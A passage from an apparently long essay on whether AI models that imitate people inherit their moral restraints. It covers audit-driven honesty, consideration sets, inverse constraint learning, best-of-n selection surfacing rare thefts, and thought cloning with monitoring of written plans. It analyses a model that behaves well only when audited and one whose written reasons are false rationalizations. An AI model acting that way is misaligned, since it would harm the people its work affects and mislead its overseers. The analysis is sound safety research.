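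A model that represents people's restraints more accurately can be a worse bookkeeper. Suppose 100 bookkeepers each get a chance to pad an invoice in an office with regular audits, and nobody does. Conscience stops 60 of them, and only the audits stop the other 40. If the company stops auditing, a faithful model of the group would pad 40 invoices out of 100. An ordinary clone trained without data on audits would still pad none, because its training data contains no padded invoices.

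The ordinary clone is safer here only because all its data came from audited months. If half the data came from months without audits, and the log didn't record which months were audited, the clone would learn to pad 20 percent of such invoices whether or not anyone was checking.

Which model is better depends on its purpose. An insurer predicting how much fraud would follow the end of audits needs the model that includes fear. The Danish audit experiment suggests that leaving fear out would be a serious mistake, since people declared more income when they expected an audit. A company that wants honest bookkeeping has no use for a clone that becomes dishonest when its most fearful employees do. Concern for reputation causes the same problem, since a faithful copy would be less careful with the petty-cash book.

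Conscience is a better restraint to copy. If a bookkeeper investigates because she is concerned for tenants, she still has that reason after the last audit, and a clone that responds to harm the same way would keep investigating. This depends on the clone recognizing harm in new situations and on her moral judgment being sound. A bookkeeper who thinks it wrong to write off a single cent would pass that scruple on to the clone. Concern for reputation can sometimes correct such errors, because someone who cares what clients think may notice what they consider fair.

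Recovering fear may also be worthwhile because the company could then control it. If a policy takes the expected chance of an audit as a separate input, the company can set that input permanently to "audit tomorrow". The clone would then act as the bookkeepers did when they feared an audit, at least if none of its other inputs revealed that the audits had stopped. The company would be using the data on how people behave when they expect audits instead of copying how they behave without them.

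To separate the motives, the learner needs records of cases where the motives lead to different actions, such as temptations that arose when an audit was unlikely. At a rate of 1 temptation in 500 decisions, 1,000 unaudited decisions would contain about two temptations.

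## Plans people rejected or never considered

When the bookkeeper resists a temptation, the log shows an ordinary entry. It doesn't show the plan she turned down, or the many others that she rejected for practical reasons or never considered. Suppose an account is $180 over because someone paid in cash. She could pocket the money, but she thinks that would be wrong. She could ask the bank who paid it in, but the bank doesn't record names for cash. She could also check the amount against the list of tenants who recently moved out. That would identify the money's owner in ten minutes, but nobody at the company has thought of it.

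Behavioral cloning treats all of these absences alike. A neural network typically computes a score $z_b$ for each possible action $b$ and turns the scores into probabilities. When the log shows that she took action $a$, training adjusts the scores to raise $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$. For any other action $b$, the effect of its score on this quantity is

$$\frac{\partial \ln \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial z_b} = -\pi(b \mid s).$$

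Training therefore lowers the score of an unchosen action in proportion to the probability the clone currently gives it, whatever her reason for not choosing it. If the clone initially gives 1 percent each to the theft, the pointless question and the clever check, training pushes their scores down equally. A real network also generalizes between similar actions, so the three probabilities may diverge, depending on how the network represents the actions.

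The reasons matter once circumstances change. Asking the bank becomes sensible if it starts recording names. Checking against the move-out list would have been a good idea all along, and stealing from a tenant is still wrong.

### Options outside the consideration set

Economists have a similar problem with shoppers. Someone who never buys a certain brand may dislike it, or may not know it exists. A *consideration set* is the set of options a person actually thinks of before choosing. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, credit Manski (1977) with models that give each possible consideration set a probability. The probability of choosing option $j$ is then

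$$s_j = \sum_{C \ni j} \pi_C \, s_j^{*}(C),$$

where the sum covers every set $C$ that contains $j$, $\pi_C$ is the probability that the person considers exactly the options in $C$, and $s_j^{*}(C)$ is the probability that she picks $j$ from among them. Ordinary data reveal only the left side.

Suppose two bookkeepers each steal once in 2,000 opportunities. One thinks of stealing every time and almost always decides against it. The other thinks of it once in 100 opportunities, and steals one in every 20 times it comes to mind. Their logs look the same. Now suppose something makes both of them think of stealing at every opportunity, without making theft more attractive. The first still steals once in 2,000 opportunities, but the second steals once in 20.

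To separate the two cases, economists usually look for one variable that affects only what people consider and another that affects only what they prefer. Such variables are hard to find. An advertisement, for example, may tell people that a product exists and also make them want it.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl found a way, in some common models, to separate what people considered from what they preferred without direct data on what they considered. In one of these models, a person sticks with a default option unless it becomes bad enough to make her look at the alternatives. For example, a bookkeeper might write off discrepancies by habit, but sometimes stop to compare the time a write-off would take with the time an investigation would take. If she always made the comparison, only the difference in time would matter, so adding an hour of paperwork to write-offs would have the same effect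 as taking an hour off investigations. If she sometimes acts from habit, the extra paperwork has a larger effect, because it also makes her stop and compare more often.

Suppose she stops to think about 50 percent of discrepancies and investigates 60 percent of those, or 30 percent of all discrepancies. If investigations take an hour less, she investigates 70 percent of the discrepancies she thinks about, or 35 percent of the total. If write-offs instead take an hour more, she also investigates 70 percent of the discrepancies she thinks about, but she now thinks about 60 percent of them, so she investigates 42 percent of the total. Dividing 42 by 35 gives 1.2, the factor by which her attention rose from 50 to 60 percent. The log and the two changes in working time are therefore enough to calculate how much her attention increased, even though nobody observed it.

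For small changes, the corresponding formula is

$$\frac{\partial \ln \mu}{\partial p_0} = \frac{1}{s_j}\left[\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j}\right].$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability that the person considers all the options, $p_0$ and $p_j$ are the costs of the default and of alternative $j$, and $s_0$ and $s_j$ are the probabilities of choosing them. The equation gives only the relative change in attention, so a ratio of 1.2 fits a rise from 50 to 60 percent as well as one from 75 to 90. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone would consider the alternatives if the default became costly enough.

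The researchers tested the approach on 149 Yale students, who each made 50 choices from random subsets of ten products at random prices. The researchers knew which products had been on the screen but withheld this information from the model. The true effect of a product's price on its chance of appearing was 0.15, and the model's two estimates were 0.137 and 0.133. A conventional model, which assumed that students always saw all ten products, treated products they hadn't seen as products they didn't want. It gave one of the less frequently shown products a value of −1.41 relative to a reference product. When the researchers accounted for what had been on the screen, the value was +0.37, meaning that students preferred it to the reference product. The new model also gave it a positive value, though its two estimates, 1.47 and 0.61, were imprecise.

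More than 90 percent of people with prescription drug insurance under Medicare, the US program mainly for older people, stay with their plan from one year to the next. Moving them automatically to a cheaper plan could help if they stay because they haven't looked at the alternatives, but it could leave them worse off if they stay because changing plans is a burden. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimate that moving everyone would bring almost no benefit on average, whereas moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits.

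They did not study moral restraints, and their method would be harder to apply to them. The formula divides by $s_j$, which is zero if nobody ever steals. The method also assumes that unrecorded influences on attention are unrelated to unrecorded influences on preference, but a scrupulous bookkeeper may seldom think of stealing for the same reason she would refuse to do it. Finally, an option can be missing from a consideration set either because it is unavailable or because nobody thought of it, and the model does not distinguish the two.

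Other changes in the office could help to tell the reasons apart. The examples below are inferences from the bookkeeper's case.

| Why the plan is missing from the log | What might bring it into the log | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | Someone mentions it | A new colleague suggests checking the move-out list |
| It wouldn't work | It starts to work | The bank begins to record who pays in cash |
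| She thinks it is wrong | The fact that makes it wrong changes | The former tenant tells her to keep the $180 |
| She is afraid of being caught | Detection becomes unlikely | The company stops its audits |

Each change would have to happen separately, and the learner would need data on when it happened. If the audits stopped in the same month that a colleague mentioned how easy it would be to take the money, a theft the next month would not show which change had led to it.

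### Immoral acts that people treat as impossible

An honest bookkeeper may think of stealing and decide against it, or the idea may never occur to her. The Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) illustrates the difference with a hungry office worker who notices a candy bar on an absent colleague's desk. Some people would leave it because taking it is wrong, and others because of the risk. But many might immediately think that taking it isn't even possible.

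That suggestion comes from experiments in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017). Participants read short stories about people with a problem and judged whether various actions were possible. In one story, Josh's car breaks down on the way to the airport. The actions included an ordinary one (hailing a taxi), one unlikely to work (banging on the car to fix it), a physically impossible one (teleporting), an immoral one (sneaking onto public transportation) and an irrational one (selling his car in exchange for a ride). Half of the participants had 1.5 seconds to judge each action and half had unlimited time. Both groups judged the same 144 possibilities.

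The time limit made no real difference for ordinary actions. *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips's summary in TheScienceBreaker, reports that people with unlimited time rarely called immoral or irrational actions impossible, but people who had to hurry did so almost 40 percent of the time across the two categories combined. In a separate account, Phillips (2017) notes that the effect was smaller for irrational actions than for immoral ones.

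Quick judgments of what is possible also seem to matter when people aren't in a hurry. Phillips and Cushman examined other judgments that depend on what a person could have done, such as whether someone was forced to act, and found that they matched the quick judgments of possibility more closely than the reflective ones.

Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the main result in *The moral landscape of war*, a study whose plan a journal reviewed before data collection. The result varied with how immoral an act was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. Watkins and Brandt had expected the different moral rules of war to change what people treated as possible, but the results did not follow the predicted pattern.

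*Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* later tested 240 actions in 12 stories. In one story, Emily discovers that the cake she baked for her son's class contains nuts, and one child is allergic. Different groups judged whether each action was morally acceptable, whether the character should do it, or whether it met one of three similar standards. For immoral actions, the average correlation between these judgments was 0.83 when people answered within about a second and a half, but 0.23 when they took longer. People who answered quickly were also more likely to say that improbable, irrational or impossible actions were not permissible.

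This complicates the original finding. People in a hurry may have a single, general sense that an action is out of the question, and call it "impossible" or "not allowed" depending on what the experimenter asks. There is a similar doubt about research in which three- to five-year-olds often say that stealing would take magic. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* gives reasons not to take such denials at face value. For instance, children also tend to deny that improbable events can happen, yet six- to eight-year-olds report difficulty picturing only impossible events, not improbable ones.

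The experiments also named each action before asking about it, so they did not measure whether participants would have thought of it themselves. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) defines an option as a mental representation of something the person might decide to do. Many physically possible actions never become options in this sense, and those that do usually seem more or less attractive as soon as they come to mind. A participant's judgment that an action is impossible is therefore only indirect evidence that the action would not have come to mind.

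Better evidence would come from research on which actions people think of unprompted. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and concluded that by default people consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. They suggest this helps people decide, because nobody can examine every possible action. Stealing is rarely a good solution to an everyday problem, so leaving it out saves time. The same shortcut could make people miss a good but unusual solution, like the check against the move-out list.

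The philosophy article *If Veganism Is Not a Choice* discusses vegans who never think of buying animal products. They have not considered and rejected the purchase, though it is not strictly impossible for them. The article quotes the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch: "I can only choose within the world I can see".

If conscience often works this way, many restraints leave no rejected plan to record. The bookkeeper could write in a diary about a theft she considered and rejected, but not about one she never thought of. It is unclear how common each case is. The experiments suggest that immoral options get less attention than ordinary ones, but they don't show how often a person with a real opportunity to steal fails to notice it.

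### Inferring a prohibition from a path not taken

Sometimes a learner can infer a restraint from an attractive option that a person repeatedly passes up. Methods that do this are called *inverse constraint learning*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that looks for the shortest path across a grid. Its first path goes straight to the goal, but the human demonstrator took a detour. The program marks the part of its path that the demonstrator never visited as off limits, then plans again. It repeats these two steps until its path matches the demonstrator's.

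Suppose a man walks to work each morning. A shortcut through his neighbor's garden would be worth 10 to him, and the street is worth 7. Many models of human choice allow for mistakes by making the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its reward. If both routes are open to him, the probability that he takes the street is

$$\frac{e^{7}}{e^{7} + e^{10}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3}} \approx 0.047.$$

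The probability that he takes it five mornings in a row is $0.047^5$, or about 2.4 in 10 million. If something rules out the garden, the probability is 1. The five walks therefore favor a prohibition by about 4 million to one. A learner that initially gave a prohibition one chance in 1,000 would end up more than 99.9 percent sure of it.

The calculation depends on knowing what the garden is worth to him. If he hates mud, say, and the shortcut is worth only 4, he would take the street 95 percent of the time even without a prohibition, and the probability of five street walks in a row would be 78 percent. The evidence for a prohibition then shrinks from 4 million to one to about 1.3 to one. If the shortcut is worth 0, the probability of five street walks rises to 99.5 percent, and they are almost no evidence of a prohibition.

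*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the learner already knows the reward, because it is hard to tell whether a person is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward, or both. Liu and colleagues explain that methods in this field generally make the same assumption, because many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations.

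Even a learner that knows the man's reward can infer a prohibition that doesn't exist if he has never noticed the gap in his neighbor's fence. The shortcut would be worth 10 to him if he knew about it, so his five walks would still produce odds of 4 million to one in favor of a prohibition. The same would happen if the gap were too narrow for him but the learner thought he could get through. In the bookkeeper's office, checking the move-out list would save hours, but nobody ever does it. A learner that counted saved time as a reward could conclude that the check is forbidden, just as it could for theft.

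Neither a clean record nor a correctly inferred prohibition shows why a man held back. He may have respected his neighbor's property or feared the neighbor's dog.

People also sometimes break their own rules. A learner that assumes prohibitions are absolute will rule out a ban on crossing the garden after seeing a single walk through it. Gaurav and colleagues infer *soft* constraints, which people have to satisfy only on average. Their example is a limit of three units of energy per trip, which some trips may exceed if others use less. They tried the method in simulations and on data from real highway driving. A soft constraint can account for a bookkeeper who occasionally breaks a rule, but a clone that follows the constraint may occasionally break the rule too.

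The learner may also find a different prohibition from the one the person had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver avoiding trees in a forest. The real prohibition covers only the places where the trees stand. But a driver heading for a tree at high speed can't stop in the last few meters, so a skilled driver never gets into that situation. The recordings therefore contain no examples of it, and the learner treats it as forbidden too.

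Engineers call the enlarged region a *backward reachable tube*. It contains the failure states and every state from which failure is inevitable. Qadri and colleagues prove that a driver who avoids only the trees and one who avoids the whole tube have the same best policies. An observer therefore can't tell from safe demonstrations which prohibition the driver was following. In an idealized version of inverse constraint learning, the learner recovers exactly the tube.

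The size of the tube depends on the vehicle. A car with better brakes could safely go closer to the trees than the learned constraint allows. A heavy truck could satisfy the constraint and still crash, because it needs more room to stop. Qadri and colleagues conclude that a learned constraint does not easily transfer to a system that moves differently from the demonstrator's.

A deadline could have the same effect in an office, although they studied only physical systems. Suppose the bookkeeper has to return deposits by the 30th and needs two days to trace an owner. She always starts by the 28th, so a learner may infer a rule against starting later. A program that can trace an owner in an hour would follow this rule needlessly. One that needs five days could start on the 28th, obey the rule, and return every deposit late. To apply her restraint to a new system, the learner would have to separate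 the deadline she cares about from the time she needs to meet it.

### Choosing the best of many plans

If the bookkeepers in a company's data never steal, a clone trained on that data should hardly ever steal, even if the company doesn't infer any prohibitions. Imitation alone may be good enough for a clone that produces one plan and carries it out, but it offers much less protection when another program searches through many of the clone's plans for the best one.

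The usual way of turning scores into probabilities never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. Training also lowers an action's score more and more slowly as its probability falls. Suppose the clone proposes pocketing the money once in 1,000 plans. In *best-of-n* selection, the clone produces $n$ plans, a second program scores them, and the company uses the plan with the highest score. If the theft would outscore every other plan, and the clone produces its plans independently, the company ends up with the theft whenever it appears at least once. For a plan with probability $p$, the chance of that is

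$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.001$, the chance rises from about 1 percent for 10 plans to almost 10 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000, even though the clone stays the same.

A forbidden plan is quite likely to score well, because restraints by definition rule out actions that would serve the task. If the second program scores plans only on how quickly an account balances, pocketing the $180 could score higher than every honest plan. Reinforcement learning with the same scores would also make that plan more common.

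The result changes if the score includes the tenant's loss, which the log doesn't record. Theft might then rank below every honest plan, so the company would use it only if all 1,000 plans were thefts.

If the company relied on rarity alone to keep the chance of selecting a theft below 1 percent with 1,000 plans, the clone could propose theft no more than about once in 100,000 plans. Confirming that rate would take about 300,000 test plans with no thefts, because after $N$ independent plans without a theft, the company can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below roughly $3/N$. After 1,000 such plans, the rate could still be up to 3 in 1,000, at which the best of 1,000 plans would be a theft about 95 percent of the time.

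The company could instead block every plan that doesn't appear in its records. That would stop the theft, but also the check against the move-out list. A large part of the reason to search through 1,000 plans is to find good ideas that nobody has tried.

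## Whether text about human deliberation supplies the missing causes

The bookkeeper's log doesn't record temptations, scruples or abandoned plans, but people often write about them. She might write in her diary, "Someone paid $180 too much, in cash. I could have kept it and nobody would have noticed. Then I thought of the old man who moved out last week, and I spent the afternoon tracing it." The entry includes a plan she considered, her reason for dropping it, and the fact her conscience responded to.

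Confessions and court testimony describe dishonest plans that people carried out. Advice columns point out options the reader hadn't thought of and explain what is wrong with some of them. Novels follow a character's thoughts for hundreds of pages. *Narrated deliberation* is text in which a person, real or fictional, reports the thoughts that led to or away from an action. Such text can contain an explicit prohibition, whereas a learner with only a record of behavior has to infer the prohibition from the shortcuts people didn't take.

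### A note beside each decision

Narration is a proxy for hidden causes, as the account column was for ownership, and its usefulness depends on how often it is right. The bookkeeper in the earlier example learns from phone calls which half of her discrepancies involve a tenant's money, and she investigates exactly those. Her clone, which doesn't have the calls, wrongly writes off a tenant's money in 25 percent of all cases.

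Now suppose that after each call, and before she chooses, she jots down a thought such as "probably a deposit". She writes in a hurry, so the note is right about the owner only 90 percent of the time, with mistakes equally common in both directions. The clone gets the notes as an extra column, and someone keeps writing them after it takes over. In the log, she wrote off 90 percent of the discrepancies whose notes point to the company and 10 percent of those whose notes point to a tenant. The clone learns these rates. When the money is a tenant's, it therefore writes it off with probability

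$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18.$$

Tenants own the money in half of all cases, so wrongful write-offs fall to 9 percent of the total. A clone that always takes the most likely action, instead of sampling from its probabilities, makes wrongful write-offs only when the note is wrong, and these are 5 percent of the total. If notes are right with probability $q$, the rate of wrongful write-offs is $q(1-q)$ with sampling and $(1-q)/2$ without it.

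| How often the note is right | Wrongful write-offs if the clone samples | Wrongful write-offs if it takes the likeliest action |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 16% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.5% |

Statistical methods can sometimes get more out of a proxy. Let $x$ be the share of her write-offs that really involved a tenant's money. The share of her write-offs with a note that points to a tenant is then

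$$0.9x + 0.1(1 - x) = 0.1 + 0.8x.$$

The share in the log is 10 percent, so $x$ must be zero. The company learns that she never wrote off a tenant's money, although one in ten of the notes beside her write-offs suggests that she did. To calculate this, the company must know how often the notes are wrong and assume that their errors don't depend on what she chose. If the notes were right only half the time, the share would be 50 percent for any $x$, so the company couldn't infer $x$ from it.

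*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) develops a more general method of this kind. Its example is medical records in which a doctor chose treatments partly because of unrecorded warning signs. The method uses proxies among the recorded situations, actions and rewards to estimate how well a policy would do without access to those signs. It also needs proxies informative enough to make the calculation invertible, and in the 50 percent case above they are not.

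Knowing the bookkeeper's rule doesn't tell the clone which discrepancies belong to tenants, though. It still has only the notes to go by.

### Models that write their own thoughts

Usually nobody will be available to write a note for each decision. A clone could instead learn from narrated decisions to write such notes itself, and then act on them.

In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, started the Visible Thoughts Project to collect data for this purpose, with a budget of $1.2 million. It wanted text adventures in which the author running the game writes down their thoughts before each piece of the story. MIRI planned about 100 adventures of 1,000 steps each, with roughly 250 words of thoughts per step, and estimated that writing them would take 20 author-years. The thoughts had to help produce the story, not be added afterwards as comments,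 so that someone could later change a model's thoughts and get a different but sensible continuation. MIRI announced in May 2024 that it had shut the project down.

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, tested a similar idea in a simulated world of rooms, doors, keys and balls, where an agent has to carry out instructions such as putting one object next to another. Each demonstration records the instruction $m$ and, at each step $t$, an observation $o_t$, a thought $z_t$ and an action $a_t$. One network learns to write the thought and another learns to choose an action in light of it. Together they minimize

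$$-\sum_{t}\Big[\alpha \ln \pi_u(z_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, z_{1:t-1}) + \ln \pi_l(a_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, z_t)\Big].$$

The first term applies the behavioral cloning objective to the thoughts, weighted by $\alpha$. The second is ordinary behavioral cloning with the thought as an extra input.

With a million demonstrations, thought cloning learned faster than behavioral cloning and ended with a higher success rate. A network of nearly the same design that didn't learn from the recorded thoughts did substantially worse, so the extra parameters were not the reason. The advantage grew in tasks that were longer or more complicated than most training tasks. When Hu and Clune supplied the agent with correct thoughts, it succeeded almost every time, even in the hardest tasks.

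The researchers could also stop the agent when it wrote down a plan they had declared unsafe, such as picking up a ball, and this prevented almost all unsafe actions. A company could similarly stop a clone that wrote "I'll keep the $180".

However, the demonstrations came from a program that solves the tasks by fixed rules, and Hu and Clune translated its internal states into English. A line such as "Open red door to explore" was therefore the actual reason for the next action, apart from some random noise they added. They hope to use videos of people who talk while they play or work, but warn that a model could also inherit "false yet persuasive rationalizations" from them.

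Even perfectly honest thoughts would not supply a missing phone call. A model that first writes a thought $z$ with the frequency that people have it in situation $s$, and then acts as people with that thought do, takes action $a$ with probability

$$\sum_z P(z \mid s)\,P(a \mid s, z) = P(a \mid s).$$

An ordinary clone learns this probability. If half of the bookkeeper's notes read "probably a deposit", the clone writes that sentence half the time, at random. It still wrongly writes off a tenant's money in 25 percent of cases, but now gives a reason each time. The clone treats its own sentence as if it were information from a caller, which is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

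The equation assumes unlimited data and familiar situations. Hu and Clune's agents had limited data and often met unfamiliar tasks. They received the same observations with or without thoughts, so the thoughts must have helped them learn to use those observations better. Thoughts could likewise help the bookkeeper's clone if the log recorded who owned the money and the clone had failed to learn why that mattered.

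### Filling in thoughts that nobody wrote down

Most text omits the thinking that produced it. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat a published text as the compressed result of a longer thought process and have a language model write out what the author may have been thinking. In their main experiment, GPT-4o-mini added background knowledge and reasoning steps to a collection of mathematical web pages. They then continued training a small language model (1.1 billion parameters) on the expanded collection and tested it on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

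| Training text | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% |
| A larger supply of original pages, without repetition | 11.2% |
| Paraphrases that include reasoning steps | 19.4% |
| Original pages with separately marked thoughts | 25.4% |

Some of the improvement may come from what GPT-4o-mini knows about mathematics. In a further experiment, a small model started from a limited set of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, then wrote its own and trained on them. It improved over at least three rounds. For each passage $X$, it wrote several candidate thoughts $Z$ and picked one at random, with weights

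$$w = \frac{p(Z, X)}{q(Z \mid X)},$$

where $q$ is the probability of writing that thought after seeing the passage and $p$ is the model's joint probability for the thought and the passage. The weights favor thoughts that are plausible in themselves and make the passage likely.

Inferring the thoughts behind a text works for mathematics, where a derivation that leads to the right result is useful whether or not the author had it in mind. It is less reliable for motives, because several can lead to the same act. Suppose the passage is "She investigated the $180", and the candidate thoughts are "It belongs to a tenant" and "The auditors come on Monday". If both make an investigation equally likely, the model's choice depends on the prior probability it assigns to each thought. A model that assigns concern for tenants three times the probability of fear of auditors would add the concern to about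 75 out of 100 such passages, even if fear was the real reason in every one. Ruan and colleagues did not test their method on moral choices.

The order of the text also matters, because a language model writes from left to right, so a reason that comes after an action can't have influenced it. Diaries and memoirs often report the action first, as in "I spent the afternoon tracing it, because I felt sorry for him." A model that imitates this order learns to act and then explain. Ruan and colleagues place the added thoughts before a passage to teach the model to use them in writing it, and after the passage to teach the model to infer them.

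### Explanations that show which column matters

Explanations can also help a clone that has the right information but relies on the wrong part of it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained clones on a game of picking the odd object out of a group. In the training data, the correct object always differed from the rest in shape, color and texture, so the demonstrations couldn't show which feature counted. The clones also learned to predict a written explanation of each choice, which mentioned only one of the features. In the test, one object had the odd shape, another the odd color and a third the odd texture. Clones trained with explanations about shape tended to pick the object with the odd shape, and likewise for color and texture. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*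 (2021) had earlier found the same effect in agents that learn by trial and error.

The bookkeeper's compliance note created a similar problem, because it predicted her investigations even better than the owner column did. Suppose each investigation in the log also came with the sentence "The money belongs to a former tenant", and the clone had to predict both the sentence and the action. Training would then encourage the clone to use the owner column. The clone might still use the compliance note to predict the action, since training doesn't require it to use the same information for both, but the game suggests that the explanation would often influence the choice too. The explanations would be needed only during training.

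Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a clone can learn to discover missing facts for itself. Each task had five variables, A to E, which influenced one another in ways that changed from task to task. The expert in the recordings first altered each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. D did not influence E in any training task. In some tests, altering D was the best way to raise E, and the clone still earned close to the maximum reward.

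A bookkeeper's clone could learn something comparable from written accounts of how people trace an owner. If it can phone the bank, it doesn't have to guess what the bank would have told her. The researchers point out that their causal systems were small and simple, and that confounding remains a problem for learners that only observe.

Spoken thoughts can also help to choose between accounts of one person's behavior. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (May 2026), Xie, Jagadish and colleagues used data from 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between risky options. A language model wrote small programs to predict each person's choices, either from earlier choices alone or from the choices and the recorded thoughts. Including the thoughts improved the fit to choices left out of the prompt for 59.7 percent of the participants. For 69.4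 percent, it changed the class of the best program, for example from one that compares the options directly to one that works out an overall value for each option.

The second figure is hard to interpret because the language model writes different programs each time it runs, and Xie and colleagues don't report how often the class would change between two runs on the same data. A better fit is also only indirect evidence that a program describes what someone was thinking. But the study does address the problem that a scrupulous bookkeeper and a frightened one can leave identical log entries.

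### Whether people know why they acted

Training a clone on an explanation makes it more likely to rely on the causes the explanation mentions, whether or not they are the real ones. If the bookkeeper believes she investigates out of concern for tenants, but actually does so because an audit is near, a clone trained on her diary will learn the wrong cause.

Psychologists have long disagreed about how well people know their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which researchers changed people's behavior and asked them about their feelings. In one, participants took painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to a second round. Experimenters gave some of them a good reason to continue, such as the importance of the research, and others a poor one. Those given the poor reason learned better in the second round and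 reacted less physically to the shocks, apparently because they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful than the others did. In most of the reviewed studies, the treatment changed what people did without significantly changing what they reported.

In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own views and changed their opinions as a result. When asked what they had thought a week before, they reported their new opinion instead of their old one. A bookkeeper who gradually comes to accept careless write-offs might similarly write in her memoirs that she never saw anything wrong with them.

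Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people explain their behavior, they often apply a general theory of what would make someone act that way. Their explanation is accurate if the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the bookkeeper's diary should be fairly reliable about whether it mattered whose money was involved, since that is an obvious reason to investigate, and less reliable about the effect of a bad night's sleep. Conscience and fear of an audit are both plausible reasons, so a general theory would not help her much to tell which one moved her.

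Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what the experimenter asks and when. People who think aloud while working on a task can report whatever has their attention. Reports become inaccurate when the experimenter asks about something people never attended to, because they then have to infer an answer. Asking people to remember one specific decision also differs from asking them to explain their general habits.

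This defense covers only a small part of what people write. Diaries, testimony and memoirs come after the event, and they are largely about motives. Ericsson and Simon themselves say that for many activities, people may not have direct access to their motives, or any access at all. They also accept Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people who explained their behavior afterwards were no better than outside observers at identifying what had influenced it.

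More recent evidence is more favorable to self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) reports five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes or movies, and then described how they had chosen. When the researchers compared these descriptions with models fitted to the choices, they found that people often knew how they had decided and were more accurate than informed observers. However, people have little reason to deceive themselves about such choices, whereas they do have a reason when they choose between honesty and $180.

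Thinking aloud could also change the decision. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) asked 640 people to speak while they solved arithmetic puzzles. They took about seven seconds longer per puzzle than people who worked in silence and solved 49 percent of the puzzles, compared with 53 percent for the silent group, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.067$). The same puzzles were hard for both groups, and an earlier meta-analysis of 94 studies found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behavior. But arithmetic involves no temptation. A bookkeeper who speaks her thoughts into a microphone has an audience, which the dictator experiments suggest would make her more generous.

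The method also produces gaps. Wurgaft and colleagues had to discard 1,240 of their 6,400 recordings because the participants said nothing relevant in them, even though a program reminded them to speak when they fell silent.

### Thoughts that never reach the page

A diary can record a restraint only if the writer noticed it, and people may never think of some immoral options. Habit has a similar effect. Ericsson and Simon note that as people repeat a task, their thinking becomes automatic and leaves fewer intermediate steps to report. A bookkeeper might agonize over a stranger's deposit in her first month but, after ten years, send one back without deliberating.

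Diaries therefore overrepresent difficult decisions. Suppose she has 100 chances to steal, doesn't think of it in 90 of them, and struggles with the idea in the other 10. She gives in twice and writes about all 10 struggles. She stole in 20 percent of the cases in the diary, but in only 2 percent of all cases. If a clone learned only from the diary how she handles such chances, it could steal ten times as often as she did. Combining the diary with the log would correct this if the log covered all 100 chances and showed which ones ended in theft.

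Writers also have reasons to lie. A defendant wants a lighter sentence, and a memoirist wants readers to like her. In the earlier example, 100 bookkeepers all pass up a chance to pad an invoice, 60 out of conscience and 40 only because of the audits. If half of those 40 claim to have acted from conscience, 80 of the 100 reports cite conscience, and 20 of those are false. A model that treated every report as true would predict 20 padded invoices once the audits stopped, when the real number would be 40.

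People may be more candid when they write anonymously or long after anyone could punish them, but an anonymous writer may also confess to an invented crime. Without a record of what the person did, a learner can't tell a candid account from an invented one.

A fictional character's thoughts don't record a real decision. MIRI's instructions for its text adventures separated reasoning about the fictional world from reasoning about the story. A character might spare his rival out of pity, but the author may have kept the rival alive because she needs him in the last chapter. Her plan for the plot is then a common cause of the pity and the mercy, and the pity may have caused nothing.

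Novels still show which motives writers and readers find believable, because readers would object to characters whose thoughts made no sense of their actions. Their sense of a believable motive is close to the general theory that, according to Nisbett and Wilson, people use to explain themselves. A model could learn that theory very well from a large library, including the idea that decent people return other people's money. It would then have a detailed account of how people think restraints work, which might differ from how restraints actually work.

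### Thoughts written by a model

Developers who find too little human narration could have a language model generate more, as Ruan and colleagues did with mathematics. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, compared model-generated narration with human narration. They used 630 remarks from 10 students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems, and asked GPT-4.1 to play a novice and supply the next remark.

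The model's remarks were longer and more elaborate than the students', and more closely connected to what came before. Where a student said only "Two atoms", the model wrote that it would lay everything out step by step and then nearly solved the problem. More information about the problem made its remarks even smoother. The model also overestimated the students' chance of getting the next step right. Its estimates averaged 69 percent, while the students succeeded about 36 percent of the time. With more information, its average estimate rose to 83 percent.

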